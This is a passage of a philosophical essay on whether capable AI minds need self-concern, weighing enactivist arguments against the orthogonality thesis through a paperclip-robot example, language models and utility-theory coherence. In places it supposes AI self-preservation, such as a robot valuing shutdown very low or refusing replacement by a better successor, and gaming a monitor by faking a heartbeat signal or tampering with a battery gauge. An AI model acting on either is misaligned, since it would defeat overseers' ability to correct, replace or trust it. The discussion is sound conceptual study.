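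Ezequiel Di Paolo, another enactive theorist, had reached a similar conclusion in *Organismically-Inspired Robotics* (2003), writing that a robot cares about what it is doing only figuratively. One of his simulations shows how an imposed condition can become disconnected from the behaviour it is meant to support. As Froese and Ziemke describe it, he evolved simulated robots to approach lights while keeping the firing rate of each artificial neuron within a set range. If a neuron left its range, a rule changed its incoming connections until it returned. Di Paolo then swapped the left and right light sensors, which made the robots avoid the light. This pushed the neurons out of range, their connections changed, and some of the robots began to approach lights again, although they had not encountered anything like the swap during their evolution.

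This is an impressive recovery for a machine whose only internal requirement came from outside. But stable neurons and successful steering went together only because the evolutionary process happened to link them. Froese and Ziemke point out that evolution could also produce a robot whose neurons stabilize while it keeps missing the light. That robot would meet its internal requirement, so nothing would cause it to change.

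Jaeger reaches the same conclusion about software. He counts an algorithm's goals as external even when nobody has specified them in detail, as with a language model trained to find patterns in text. An algorithm also does nothing to stay in existence. People can store, erase and reload it repeatedly without affecting how it performs. By this reasoning, a survival term would be another external goal, and the program would have no more to lose than before. Veloz (2025), in *Toward aitiopoietic cognition*, similarly finds no connection between the targets of machine-learning systems and any need to preserve themselves. The biologists Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, add that when a machine seems to act for itself, the agency belongs to the people who made it.

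These writers conflate two complaints, and the much weaker one is that the goal came from someone else. Babies got their hunger from natural selection and had no say in it, but the hunger is still theirs. Froese and Ziemke count a condition as external even when it comes from an evolutionary algorithm, so they would need to explain why natural selection is different. They could say that hunger tracks a need the baby has anyway, because a baby that doesn't eat will die. But that reply relies on the baby's present condition, so it would apply equally to a baby assembled in a laboratory.

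The better objection is that a system can have a survival term without having any corresponding need. Hans Jonas, whom Froese and Ziemke quote, observed that a feedback mechanism exists whether it is running or at rest, while an organism exists only as long as it keeps going. A robot with a very large $k$ still exists after someone switches it off, and it may work as well as ever when switched back on. Its utility function might assign the shutdown a very low value, but it is hard to see what the robot has lost.

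This may show that the robot doesn't really care about itself, but the term might still help it pick out what is relevant. Most of Froese and Ziemke's argument is about whether anything has meaning from the robot's own point of view. They say the limits they describe may not matter to engineers, and they grant that a designed value system can at least partly model what significance does for an agent. In Dennett's story, the robot only had to get the battery out before the bomb went off, and a signal that drew its attention to the bomb would have been useful even if the robot cared about nothing.

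Froese and Ziemke do make one claim about performance, which is that a self-producing system would be far more robust than an ordinary self-regulating device. The ordinary device protects the variables its designer chose but not the mechanism that regulates them, as a thermostat can keep a room warm but can't repair its own wiring. A self-producing system protects its whole organisation, including whatever does the protecting. They think this would also give the system a context in which things are already relevant. The claim about robustness is plausible, but a system can be very good at repairing itself, as a bacterium is, and still be far from able to notice that the bomb is on the same wagon as the battery. In a footnote, they accept that their account of meaning doesn't logically follow from the fact that living things are precarious, and they ask readers to judge it by how coherent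 the whole theory is.

### Concern as a way of being organised

Constitutive self-concern is meant to supply what the survival term lacks. Di Paolo gave a fairly exact account of it in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (2005). He noticed that self-production alone provides only a crude standard. A cell either keeps producing itself or it doesn't, so everything short of death would be equally good for it. For some conditions to be better for the cell than others, it also has to respond to the direction it is heading in.

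Let $x$ be the state of the system, and let $d(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest state in which the system would stop producing itself. In Di Paolo's terms, the system is adaptive if, at least in some circumstances when $d$ is small, it distinguishes changes that decrease $d$ from changes that increase it, and acts to slow or reverse the decrease. It can do this without a picture of the outside world, by monitoring how much effort it is making to stay as it is. A cell that searches more actively when it runs short of sugar would be an example. Froese and Ziemke hold that an agent must be adaptive, self-producing and precarious for anything to have significance for it.

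On this view, treating self-concern as one more goal on a list may be a category mistake. Gilbert Ryle's example was a visitor to Oxford who has seen the colleges, libraries and laboratories and then asks where the university is. He thinks the university is another building, when it is the way the things he has seen are organised. Similarly, in the formula $G + kS$, self-concern is something the agent values alongside paperclips, whereas an enactivist thinks of it as the organisation that makes the agent able to value anything. A bacterium is precarious without having any $k$, and raising $k$ from 0 to 50 wouldn't make a program precarious.

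Froese and Ziemke conclude from this that engineers couldn't build such an agent directly, or even evolve one by the usual methods, since both require someone to specify from outside what the agent is. Engineers would have to create conditions in which an agent could form itself. If they are right, nobody could install constitutive self-concern in a finished paperclip maximiser, and it would be hard to give an agent that had formed itself the goal of making paperclips. This difficulty wouldn't refute the weak form of the orthogonality thesis, but it would be a much bigger problem for the strong form than having to add a line of code.

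A defender of the added-goal reply can use the category point to support their own view. If constitutive self-concern isn't a goal, it doesn't displace any of an agent's goals. A mathematician needs oxygen to calculate pi, but oxygen needn't be one of her final goals. Similarly, a mind might have to run on a precarious body and still be able to have any final goal. The defender would then be claiming that a mind with such a body can have $G$, rather than adding a second goal to $G$.

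There is some support for this in biology. Jaeger accepts that organisms sometimes sacrifice themselves, and explains most cases by the benefit to their offspring or other relatives. He treats human suicide as an exception to this explanation, and remarks that overcoming the survival instinct takes considerable effort. A self-producing being can therefore act against its own self-production, and the effort suggests that it is still concerned for itself when it does. Froese and Ziemke also cite biologists who argue that the part of an organism that regulates it has to be partly independent of its metabolism, and that animals' nervous systems are. This leaves some room for what an animal pursues to vary while the chemistry that keeps it alive stays the same.

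The enactivist can reply that the critics' objection to survival terms also applies to $G$. If someone gives a precarious robot the task of making paperclips, the robot may have a real concern for itself, but the goal of making paperclips is still somebody else's, like the rule about the middle of the table. By this standard, $G$ isn't one of the robot's final goals.

People come to own goals that others gave them. A child whose parents make her practise the piano may end up devoting her life to it. Enactive theorists could explain this through habits, which Di Paolo studied with his homeostatic robots. A habit that lasts only while the agent keeps exercising it is precarious in a small way, and it can maintain itself without being about food or injury. A habit of making paperclips might become a robot's own in this sense. This would greatly help the defender by showing how a concern could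 arise from a precarious way of living and yet be about something else.

### An aim that comes with every other aim

The philosopher J. David Velleman offers a model of an aim that accompanies all of an agent's other aims. In *Practical Reflection* (1989), he describes someone walking up Fifth Avenue who suddenly can't think why he is doing so, and stops. Velleman's explanation is that people want to understand what they are doing as they do it. This wish doesn't by itself determine where anyone goes. A person on the way to buy milk and a person on the way to rob a bank both have it, and it inclines each of them to do what makes sense to them. Velleman thinks that behaviour without this aim wouldn't be action in the full sense, so if he is right, every agent has it, whatever else the agent wants.

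If self-concern worked like this, every capable mind would have to have it but could still have any final goal. Self-concern would affect how an agent made paperclips, for example by making the agent notice things that might damage it, but the agent would not be making paperclips in order to survive. This is probably the most attractive version of the added-goal reply, since it explains why every capable mind would have self-concern without treating it as an ordinary desire that happens to be universal.

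The comparison is imperfect, though. Wanting to understand what one is doing requires something else to be doing, so this aim could hardly replace all the others, whereas staying alive can easily be a creature's only aim, as it seems to be for a bacterium. An aim that comes with every goal can also make some goals harder to keep than others. Velleman's aim favours projects that fit with what a person already understands about himself, and Velleman later argued that it also gives people some push towards morality.

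### Whether self-production involves any purposes

Both the enactivists and the defender assume that a self-producing system is in some sense concerned for itself. Villalobos and Ward (2015) argue in *Living Systems* that the usual grounds for this assumption are inadequate. They compare the enactive approach with the older theory of Humberto Maturana, the biologist who developed the idea of autopoiesis with Francisco Varela. They present Maturana as holding that living things have no more goals than rivers do.

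Both theories accept that an organism and its surroundings form a loop. A bacterium's movements affect what it senses, and what it senses affects how it moves. Enactivists infer that the bacterium has a perspective from which sugar counts as food. Villalobos and Ward answer that a loop has no beginning, end or direction, so anyone who says that the bacterium moves for the sake of sugar has chosen one part of the loop to treat as the end.

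Enactivists also cite the fact that a bacterium responds to some features of its surroundings and not to others. But a candle flame is selective too, since it depends on oxygen and doesn't use argon. The water in a mug of tea dissolves material from the leaves but not from the bag. Nobody thinks that the flame wants oxygen or that the water wants tea. Villalobos and Ward allow that a closed loop and selective responses might together be enough for purposes, but they say enactivists need to explain why two features that don't imply purposes separately should do so jointly.

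This is a good objection to the arguments it addresses, but it is less effective against Di Paolo's adaptivity, which Villalobos and Ward mention but don't examine. A flame that is running out of oxygen does nothing to get more, and it doesn't make its own wax. An enactivist can say that a bacterium has purposes because it does both kinds of thing. But a pump that switches on when a tank is nearly empty also responds to an approaching limit, and nobody credits it with purposes. The enactivist would have to say that responding to limits matters only in combination with self-production, and Villalobos and Ward could ask for an explanation of that too.

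They don't claim to have shown that organisms lack purposes, and they allow that there may be other reasons to think organisms have them. If Maturana's view is correct, constitutive self-concern isn't concern at all, and premise 3 of the challenge loses its biological support.

### Machines with something to lose

The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed a way of giving machines self-concern in *Homeostasis and Soft Robotics in the Design of Feeling Machines* (2019). They ask whose goals an intelligent machine achieves, and suggest that it should have a "meta-goal" of preserving itself. They would start by making robots vulnerable, whereas engineers usually try to make them tough. The robots would have soft bodies full of sensors, with internal conditions that have to stay within a safe range. Signals about the state of the body would serve some of the functions that feelings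 serve in animals, and the machine would use them to evaluate its behaviour.

The proposal lies between a survival term and a living body. The designer chooses the meta-goal, but the robot can really tear or overheat, so the signals are about something that could happen to it. Critics like Froese and Ziemke would probably ask for more. They discuss EcoBot-II, a robot powered by microbes digesting raw biomass, and imagine a version that could gather enough food to keep itself running. They still deny that it would be metabolic in the way an organism is, because the robot doesn't produce itself and the requirement to stay charged comes from outside. A soft robot doesn't make its own parts either. If vulnerability were enough without self-production, engineers could give a paperclip maker the right kind of self-concern by building it from the right materials, and the added-goal reply would look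 rather strong.

In the essay *Who cares about a computation?* (August 2026), the mathematician David Spivak suggests a way to tell whether a system cares about something. He imagines a computer that looks after a patient and counts detecting a heartbeat as success. It could succeed by installing a device that plays the sound of a heartbeat, even as the patient dies. A person who cared about the patient would realise that the sound no longer meant anything and would rush to check on the patient. In Spivak's account, caring about something means staying answerable to its actual condition, even when this shows that one's measurements or goals were wrong.

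He then imagines an AI that takes care of the servers it runs on. He thinks it would have to be bothered when they got worse, not just keep track of their condition. He adds that "the easiest way to stop that bother should be to fix the server". If the AI could more easily switch off the alarm or learn to ignore it, it wouldn't really care. Spivak thinks animals have feelings that are hard to override because evolution removed the animals whose feelings were easy to override or wrong.

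Many survival terms would fail this test. Suppose an agent's reward for surviving depends on a battery gauge, and tampering with the gauge is easier than charging the battery. An agent that wants only the reward will tamper. But not every represented goal has this problem. If the agent's utility function depends on whether it actually persists, as $S(w)$ does, and the agent uses that function to compare plans, it can predict that tampering would leave it with a dead battery and reject the plan. Omohundro made a related point when he argued that a system with a clear goal would try to protect itself against counterfeit signs of success. Having a living body doesn't guarantee that an agent will always pass the test either, since people take painkillers and ignore their doctors.

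The test doesn't require the concern to be for oneself, either. Spivak's example of a patient is about caring for someone else, and a machine that was bothered by a shortage of paperclips would pass if making some was the easiest way to stop being bothered. If engineers could build such a machine, they might not need self-concern. Spivak bets that people will invent machines that care, and thinks that computation could in principle be enough, but he says he doesn't know how to specify what would make a machine want something. He also suspects that an AI looking after its own servers might need a network of safeguards throughout its make-up to keep it from getting distracted, which suggests that concern may be hard to put into a single component.

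### The dilemma

Someone who gives the added-goal reply has to specify which kind of self-concern to add. A term like $kS$ can be combined with any $G$ about the rest of the world, but an enactivist can object that the agent still has nothing of its own at stake, so this may not be the kind of self-concern that relevance requires.

The alternative is to start with a precarious system whose needs shape what it senses and learns. This may provide the right kind of self-concern, but we can no longer assume that $G$ stays the same while everything around it changes. In the reply, we imagine one mind with self-concern and an otherwise identical mind without it. If self-concern is part of how a mind works, such a pair may not exist, and nobody could add self-concern without affecting $G$.

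A defender can answer the first objection by saying that a survival goal might guide attention even if it isn't the agent's own. The enactivists have done more to show that the goal isn't the agent's own than to show that such a goal can't guide attention. In answer to the second objection, the defender can point to people, whose bodies are precarious and who sometimes live for music or mathematics. These goals are remote from survival, but they developed in minds that human needs had already shaped. To show that $G$ can be arbitrary, the defender would have to explain how a mind with that kind of history could come to want paperclips just as much.

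## Whether concern for oneself reveals what matters to another goal

Imagine a robot that runs a paperclip factory. It has whatever kind of self-concern is required for things to be relevant to it, and it also wants paperclips for their own sake. The robot notices that its charging cable is fraying, because it will die without power. It also notices that a bearing in the wire-bending machine is overheating, because that could start a fire. Then a supplier tells it that the next delivery of wire will be slightly thinner. Paperclips made from this wire will snap, but the change won't affect the robot's survival.

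A fact is relevant to a goal if learning it could change which action best serves that goal. Facts about the cable are relevant to survival, facts about the wire are relevant to paperclips, and facts about the bearing are relevant to both. Self-concern explains why the robot notices the cable and the bearing. For the added-goal reply to work, the robot must also notice the message about the wire among all the other messages that arrive that day.

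Giving survival more weight doesn't help the robot decide what to do about the wire if it is equally likely to survive whatever it does. The survival term in $U = G + kS$ then adds the same expected amount to every option, so only $G$ distinguishes between them, and the value of the message to the robot doesn't depend on $k$.

If wanting paperclips is enough to make the wire stand out, it is unclear why the robot needed self-concern. If only self-concern can make anything stand out, the robot will not notice whatever affects paperclips without affecting its survival. It might rank outcomes correctly by how many paperclips they contain, but it would not be able to see how to bring about the ones it prefers. The orthogonality thesis is about agents that are good at getting what they want, so this robot would not support the thesis.

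Arbital argues that wanting paperclips is reason enough for a paperclip maximiser to study physics, even if it has no curiosity about electromagnetism. It only has to understand that studying electromagnetism would lead to more paperclips. If we can see that investigating as a curious mind would produces more paperclips, a sufficiently capable maximiser would have found that policy too. The same reasoning seems to apply to self-concern. However, it assumes that the maximiser can already tell which investigations are worth making, and someone who thinks relevance depends on self-concern won't grant that.

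The defender therefore needs self-concern to be necessary for noticing things at all, while the other goal influences which things the agent notices.

### Making survival depend on paperclips

The simplest way to get a self-concerned robot to notice the wire is to make its survival depend on it. Suppose the aliens in Arbital's thought experiment give the robot electricity in exchange for its paperclips, and it has no other source. Thin wire would then alarm the robot as much as a frayed cable, because both threaten its power supply.

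This arrangement shows that self-concern can direct attention to almost anything that can be tied to one's own interests. An accountant with no love of tax law can spot a missing receipt because her job depends on it. But paperclips are now only an instrumental goal for the robot, a means of getting electricity. If someone gave it a solar panel, it would have no reason to make another paperclip. If it could fool the aliens with plastic ones, it would not object to doing so.

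Even without a solar panel or a chance to cheat, it would make different choices from an agent that values paperclips for their own sake. Let $p(n)$ be the robot's chance of surviving if it delivers $n$ paperclips, and suppose that

$$p(n) = 1 - 2^{-n/1000},$$

so that each extra thousand halves its risk of death. It can make 10,000 paperclips for certain, or it can take a gamble with an even chance of making 30,000 and an even chance of making none. A paperclip maximiser gambles, because it expects 15,000. The paid robot has a 99.9% chance of surviving if it plays safe and about a 50% chance if it gambles, so it plays safe. Other payment schemes would lead to the same kind of difference, because a probability can't exceed 1 and extra paperclips must eventually buy very little extra survival.

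Arbital holds that an agent that simply wants paperclips could make them at least as well as one working for pay. That seems right if the two agents differ only in why they ask how to make more paperclips. But if the robot noticed the wire because its survival was at stake, ending the payments removes its reason for noticing. An enactivist would deny Arbital's assumption that an agent's reason for asking a question doesn't affect its ability to find the answer.

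### A general ability that any goal could use

Perhaps the need to survive gives an agent a general ability to pick out what matters, which it can then use for any goal. The retired fisherman who bets on the weather similarly uses an old skill for a new goal, but that skill is still about the weather. A general ability would also have to work for unrelated subjects, such as wire.

Francis Heylighen's *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, which examines how organisms evaluate their surroundings, gives some support to this idea. He borrows Donald Campbell's term "vicarious selector" for an internal mechanism that rejects a bad action before it can kill the organism. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous. Other selectors, such as a bat's echolocation or a learned association between cause and effect, mainly help with prediction. An agent could use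 these for goals unrelated to survival. A robot that has learned to predict when its own joints will crack could use the same knowledge to predict when a paperclip will snap.

But Heylighen also thinks that prediction and evaluation are inseparable in practice. Vision picks out dangers and opportunities and largely ignores whatever is neutral, and thin wire is neutral to a creature that evolved only to survive. He adds that about the only general rule of thumb for narrowing a search is hill-climbing, which means repeatedly taking whichever next step looks like an improvement. To use it, an agent has to recognise improvements. Self-concern may help the robot judge whether it is getting closer to death, but the robot also needs a way to judge its progress towards a good batch of paperclips.

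An experiment could test whether the ability carries over. Researchers would train two groups of artificial agents in the same surroundings and for the same amount of time, but only one group would have to keep itself going. They would then give every agent new goals unrelated to survival, in settings full of distracting details, and measure how quickly it found the details that mattered. If the self-maintaining agents did better on a wide range of goals, including some for which their old dangers were irrelevant, this would be good evidence that self-concern produces a general ability.

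A third group should have to maintain something other than themselves, such as a lamp in another room. If those agents did equally well, the benefit would come from having something to look after, not necessarily oneself. The researchers should also remove the need for self-maintenance after training. If the agents kept their ability, they would have needed self-concern only to acquire it, and someone could perhaps copy the ability into an agent that never had self-concern.

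### Habits with standards of their own

Froese and Ziemke wanted artificial agents to produce and maintain themselves, which is very hard to engineer. *The Problem of Meaning* (2022) considers an alternative called sensorimotor autonomy, in which an agent has patterns of behaviour that sustain themselves. Smoking is one example. The habit is precarious because the nerves, muscles and surroundings that support it come to depend on regular smoking for their organisation. It doesn't help the smoker survive, and may well make survival less likely. Still, a lighter, a sheltered doorway and the time until the next break will stand out to a smoker. On this view, an agent with habits judges situations by whether they help sustain those habits.

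Huffermann (2025) similarly argues in *Living Is a Teleologically-Constituted Mode of Being* that a cognitive agent needn't in principle be a biological individual. He also accepts that the need to stay alive probably can't account for all the standards by which thinking succeeds or fails. If so, concern for one's own persistence might have to include concern for a way of life as well as for a body.

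Barandiaran and Rama's *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* gives the most detailed account of how goals could arise from habits. They compare a habit to a river that deepens its own bed, which then channels the water more strongly. A habit has a simple standard of success, because it lasts only if the agent repeats it. But they think a single habit is more like a parasite than a subject. An agent with an identity emerges only when many habits depend on one another, so that each can help or harm the rest. The agent then maintains this whole organisation of behaviour.

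Barandiaran and Rama distinguish goals from habits and describe a goal as a transient attractor. An attractor is a state that a system tends towards from a range of starting points, as a marble tends towards the bottom of a bowl. If goals were just attractors, no agent could fail, because wherever it ended up would count as its goal, and the main goal of every living thing would be to die. They therefore hold that a goal stops attracting the agent once reached, and they add three requirements. The goal must shape the behaviour from the beginning. The agent must be able to compensate for disturbances and find ways around obstacles. And when the behaviour ends, its result must affect what the agent does next, for example by leading it to try another method or give up in frustration.

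The main example is someone at a party who wants ginger ale in a particular kind of glass. There is no ginger ale in the fridge or the pantry, so she tries a shop and then a café. Finding the ginger ale and finding the glass are both means to having the drink she wants, which is a means to feeling at ease at the party. What stands out to her depends on which step she has reached. Once she has the ginger ale, cafés stop mattering and kitchen cabinets start to matter, although neither has anything to do with staying alive.

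A robot whose life revolved around making paperclips could notice the wire in the same way. After the supplier's message, it can no longer make good paperclips in its usual way, so it has to look for another. This is much closer to what the defender wants, since the robot notices the wire for the sake of making paperclips, and can do so only because it already has a precarious way of life to maintain.

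But Barandiaran and Rama put the self-maintenance of the agent's whole organisation of behaviour at the top of the structure and treat every other goal as a means to some goal above it. Making paperclips would then be instrumental again. The defender can answer that habits also help to define the organisation that the agent maintains. If making paperclips is a large part of the robot's way of life, then keeping up that way of life partly consists in making paperclips, just as playing a sonata partly consists in playing its slow movement. A pianist can love the slow movement for its own sake, and the robot might value making paperclips in the same way.

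It is less clear that a way of life built around making paperclips would produce a desire for there to be as many paperclips as possible. In the replacement test, an agent that wanted paperclips to exist would have a reason to accept the better successor, but one attached to making them might refuse. Barandiaran and Rama do allow for goals well beyond an agent's present activity. A musician may keep training for a concert hall that no longer exists, and a migrating bird may head for a breeding ground that a changed climate has made useless. So the robot could perhaps come to care about paperclips it would never make. But it would have to develop this goal during its life, because Barandiaran and Rama don't think a goal that a designer assigns to a machine gives it a purpose of its own.

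Habits can also hide what matters to a goal. In a well-known experiment, an adult hides a toy in place A several times, and a baby of eight to twelve months finds it each time. The adult then hides the toy in place B while the baby watches. After a few seconds' delay, the baby reaches for A again. Barandiaran and Rama explain this partly as a conflict between the habit of reaching for A, which tends to repeat itself, and the goal of getting the toy. The robot might likewise keep feeding thin wire into its machines because it does so every morning.

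*The Problem of Meaning* addresses the worry that the relevance problem will return. It discusses active inference, a mathematical approach in which an agent chooses actions that it expects to bring about preferred outcomes and reduce its uncertainty. There are endlessly many possible courses of action, and in most existing models the designer avoids this difficulty by fixing the options in advance. *The Problem of Meaning* hypothesizes that agents with sensorimotor autonomy will typically avoid such ill-defined problems because their history has already made their surroundings meaningful. This is plausible on an ordinary day at the factory, but less so when something changes, as it did for the babies, and things change all the time in an open-ended world.

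### Values as relevance filters

Heylighen also has an argument that would count against an arbitrary goal even in an agent with self-concern. He argues that an agent faces too many possibilities to consider them all. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns faces $30^{60}$ sequences, or about $4 \times 10^{88}$, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. Outside a game, there is no limit to what could happen next. He thinks values make the problem manageable by acting as relevance filters, which direct an agent's attention to a few things before it starts to deliberate.

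He thinks this takes a great many values. Pain, thirst, curiosity, attachment and fear respond to different things, and the brain doesn't combine them into a single score. They often conflict, which he regards as an advantage, because a value that is overridden in one situation can guide behavior in another. For example, someone walking through a forest may ignore a slight fear until a twig cracks, and then the fear changes their whole plan.

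An agent with one overriding goal would lose these filters. If it considered everything only in terms of paperclips, it would have to work out how every possible event might affect them. Heylighen imagines it trying to list the obstacles, which include rust, termites, tree roots, sunspots and nesting birds. It would also have to consider how its solutions interact, since replacing wood with metal stops termites but introduces rust. He concludes that no amount of computing power would be enough.

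Adding self-concern would barely change this. An agent with the utility function $G + kS$ has two goals instead of one, and if $k$ is small, making paperclips still overrides survival in nearly every decision. To satisfy Heylighen, the agent would need many values, each strong enough to direct its attention in some situations. Making paperclips could be one of them, perhaps the most important, but the agent would no longer be much like Bostrom's maximiser.

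However, an agent can have one final goal without referring to it at every step. A chess program may aim only to win, but it doesn't examine $10^{88}$ sequences, because it can judge which positions are promising. Similarly, in Heylighen's own account of evolution, an organism has many selectors, which natural selection kept because they contributed to fitness. A paperclip maker could also have thousands of filters that its training kept because they led to more paperclips. It would check for rust and ignore sunspots without working out the consequences of either.

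Heylighen could reply that chess is a limited environment, and that filters good enough for an open-ended one would become values in their own right, as a taste for sweetness did in people. Perhaps they would, but this would support only the claim that such an agent has many values, not that any of them has to be about the agent itself.

### Language models and borrowed relevance

Heylighen thinks language models already avoid the relevance problem, though he attributes no self-concern to them. A model produces an answer by repeatedly choosing a plausible continuation of the text so far, and its attention mechanism gives extra weight to the earlier words that matter most in context. It learned what is plausible from billions of documents whose authors had their own sense of what was worth mentioning and what was good or bad. Training on people's ratings of its answers then reinforces the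 continuations they prefer. The model therefore absorbs human values along with human knowledge, and uses both to focus on what is relevant.

Heylighen says that if its power supply failed, the model would stop and do nothing to restore it. He says it has "acquired preferences" rather than "inherent values". If he is right, a system can pick out what is relevant without caring about its own persistence, and the added-goal reply is unnecessary.

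Heylighen doesn't think this vindicates the thesis. He argues that the thesis doesn't apply to language models, because they learn knowledge and values together. He says a model asked to maximise paperclip production would never propose using human flesh, since nothing in its training would make that a plausible next step. But a model trained on text about burglars and locksmiths can describe what matters about a lock to either. It seems able to identify what is relevant to a goal without having that goal, and someone could use such knowledge to pursue paperclip production. Heylighen is also too confident in giving the human-flesh proposal zero probability, since he accepts that people can get around a model's ethical training.

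How much this tells us depends on how competent these systems are. The best-known measurements are in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which the evaluation organisation updates as it tests new systems. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that METR predicts the system will complete half the time. The tasks mostly involve software, where finding a fault can mean picking out a few relevant lines from thousands. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a new set of tasks and got results generally consistent with its earlier estimates. By May, METR had estimated the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

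An AI system can have a long time horizon without being generally competent. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on messy real-world work. He notes that benchmarks favour tasks with clear-cut success and failure. Such tasks are more like a small world than an open-ended one because somebody has already decided what counts as success.

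METR published its next update in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update included longer tasks and tasks that required judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, but its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

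An enactivist would expect models to do worst where nobody has settled in advance what matters, but they may do worse there just because they have had less useful practice at judgement. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding success, has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics and is harder to apply when success is vague or slow to confirm. Either way, doing a task worse than people is different from being unable to tell what is relevant to it. If a system without self-concern can't pick out relevant facts at all, the models' success on the long software tasks is hard to explain.

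Enactivists can say that language models get their sense of relevance from people. Hungry, busy, mortal people wrote the texts, and a model that has learned from them can attend to what those people would have attended to. This probably explains a lot of what models can do. It may explain less about skills that come from reinforcement learning, because a model can discover on its own which methods pass a test, although people still chose the problems and set the criteria for passing.

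But if a mind can borrow relevance, it doesn't need self-concern of its own. The enactivist would then be claiming only that relevance has to originate with beings that care about their own persistence. Similarly, someone has to survey the land to make a map, but a traveller can use the map without doing any surveying. This weaker claim may be true, but it doesn't imply that every capable mind cares about its own persistence, so it can't support the argument against the orthogonality thesis.

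To keep that argument, an enactivist would have to show that AI systems can borrow a sense of relevance from people only for problems people have already dealt with. Heylighen cites early evidence that AI agents do significantly worse than people on open-ended research questions, and he expects diminishing returns now that models have absorbed most of what people have written. A paperclip factory would be a poor test of this limit, because people have long written about working with wire. A better test would be a problem so new that nobody has recorded what matters to it. If systems with nothing at stake for themselves learned to handle such problems well, it would be hard to maintain that they had borrowed their sense of relevance from us.

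## Combining self-concern and another goal in a coherent agent

Suppose that a capable mind does need some concern for its own persistence and can also notice what matters for making paperclips. The two concerns will eventually favour different actions. For example, the factory robot might be able to triple its output by running a machine that could explode and destroy the robot. The robot needs some way to settle such conflicts, but it might settle them inconsistently.

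Roughly, an agent's preferences are coherent at a given time if they fit together well enough that acting on them isn't self-defeating. They can be coherent now even if the agent will have different preferences next year.

### Five ways to combine survival and paperclips

Suppose the robot has to choose one of three plans.

| Plan | Chance of surviving | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 100 |
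| B | 0.95 | 150 |
| C | 0.80 | 300 |

If the agent uses the weighted sum $G + kS$, it scores each option by multiplying its chance of surviving by $k$, the number of paperclips survival is worth to it, and adding the expected number of paperclips. At $k = 500$, A scores 595, B scores 625 and C scores 700, so it picks C. At $k = 1{,}100$, the scores are 1,189, 1,195 and 1,180, so it picks B. At $k = 2{,}000$, they are 2,080, 2,050 and 1,900, so it picks A. It switches from C to B when $k$ passes 1,000 and from B to A when $k$ passes 1,250.

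The choice therefore depends entirely on an exchange rate that has to come from somewhere else. Whatever the rate, enough paperclips will outweigh survival. Even at a rate of 2,000 paperclips, the robot would prefer certain death and 2,100 paperclips to plan A.

A robot that gives survival strict priority picks the plan with the highest chance of surviving and considers paperclips only to break ties. It picks A, and would still pick A if C produced 300 billion paperclips. The rule's weakness is that exact ties are rare, so paperclips hardly ever affect what the robot does.

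Another robot might insist on a minimum chance of surviving and make as many paperclips as it can within that limit. With a minimum of 0.90, it rejects C and picks B. But it would also choose a 0.90 chance of surviving and 151 paperclips over certain survival and 150, yet turn down a billion paperclips if its chance of surviving were 0.899. It also needs a rule for when no plan meets the minimum, such as picking the safest one. The period the minimum covers must be specified too, because a robot that accepts a 0.90 chance on each of ten independent plans has only about a 35% chance of surviving them all.

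Self-concern could also take the form of a need that stops mattering once the robot has met it. Let $r$ be the number of days of power in the robot's battery, and let

$$U = G + c\,\min(r, 10).$$

Each of the first ten days of stored power is worth $c$ paperclips, and any more is worth nothing in itself. This seems closer to how hunger works than a simple survival term does. But the designer has to specify when the need counts. If it counts only once, at the end of a job, the robot has no final reason to exist after that. If it counts every day, a need that is small on any one day can become very large over a lifetime. For example, if a full battery is worth 5 paperclips a day, 10,000 more days with a full battery are worth 50,000 paperclips.

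Finally, the robot might have two separate drives, one aimed only at survival and the other only at making paperclips, with a trigger such as a loud noise or a low battery determining which is in control. The robot never has to decide how many paperclips its survival is worth. But neither drive accounts for how its choices set back the other's goal, and the robot may have no other mechanism that does.

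### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

The usual standard of coherence comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who set out conditions on preferences among lotteries in 1944. A lottery here is any option that leads to various outcomes with known probabilities, so plans A, B and C are all lotteries. In plain words, the four axioms are:

- **Completeness:** given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
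- **Transitivity:** if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers a gamble between X and Z to Y when the chance of Z is small enough, and prefers Y to the gamble when the chance of X is small enough.
- **Independence:** if the agent prefers X to Y, then it prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y, provided that the rest of the gamble is the same.

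Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if it maximises the expected value of some utility function. The weighted sum is a utility function, so a robot that maximises its expected value satisfies the axioms. So does a robot with a bounded need, as long as the need concerns what actually happens, such as how much power the robot ends up with.

If the robot instead stopped caring about its *probability* of surviving once this reached, say, 0.95, it would violate the independence axiom. *On The Independence Axiom* explains that independence makes preferences linear in probabilities, so a rise in the chance of surviving from 0.95 to 0.96 must matter exactly as much as a rise from 0.50 to 0.51.

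The survival floor breaks independence. With a floor of 0.90, the robot prefers B to C. Suppose it will toss a fair coin before starting work. If the coin lands tails, it will spend the day safely switched off and make nothing. If the coin lands heads, it will carry out the plan it chose beforehand. Before the toss, choosing C gives it a 0.90 chance of surviving and 150 expected paperclips, while choosing B gives it a 0.975 chance and 75 expected paperclips. Neither is below the floor, so it chooses C. But once the coin lands heads, C gives it only a 0.80 chance of surviving, which is below the floor, so the robot wants to switch to B.

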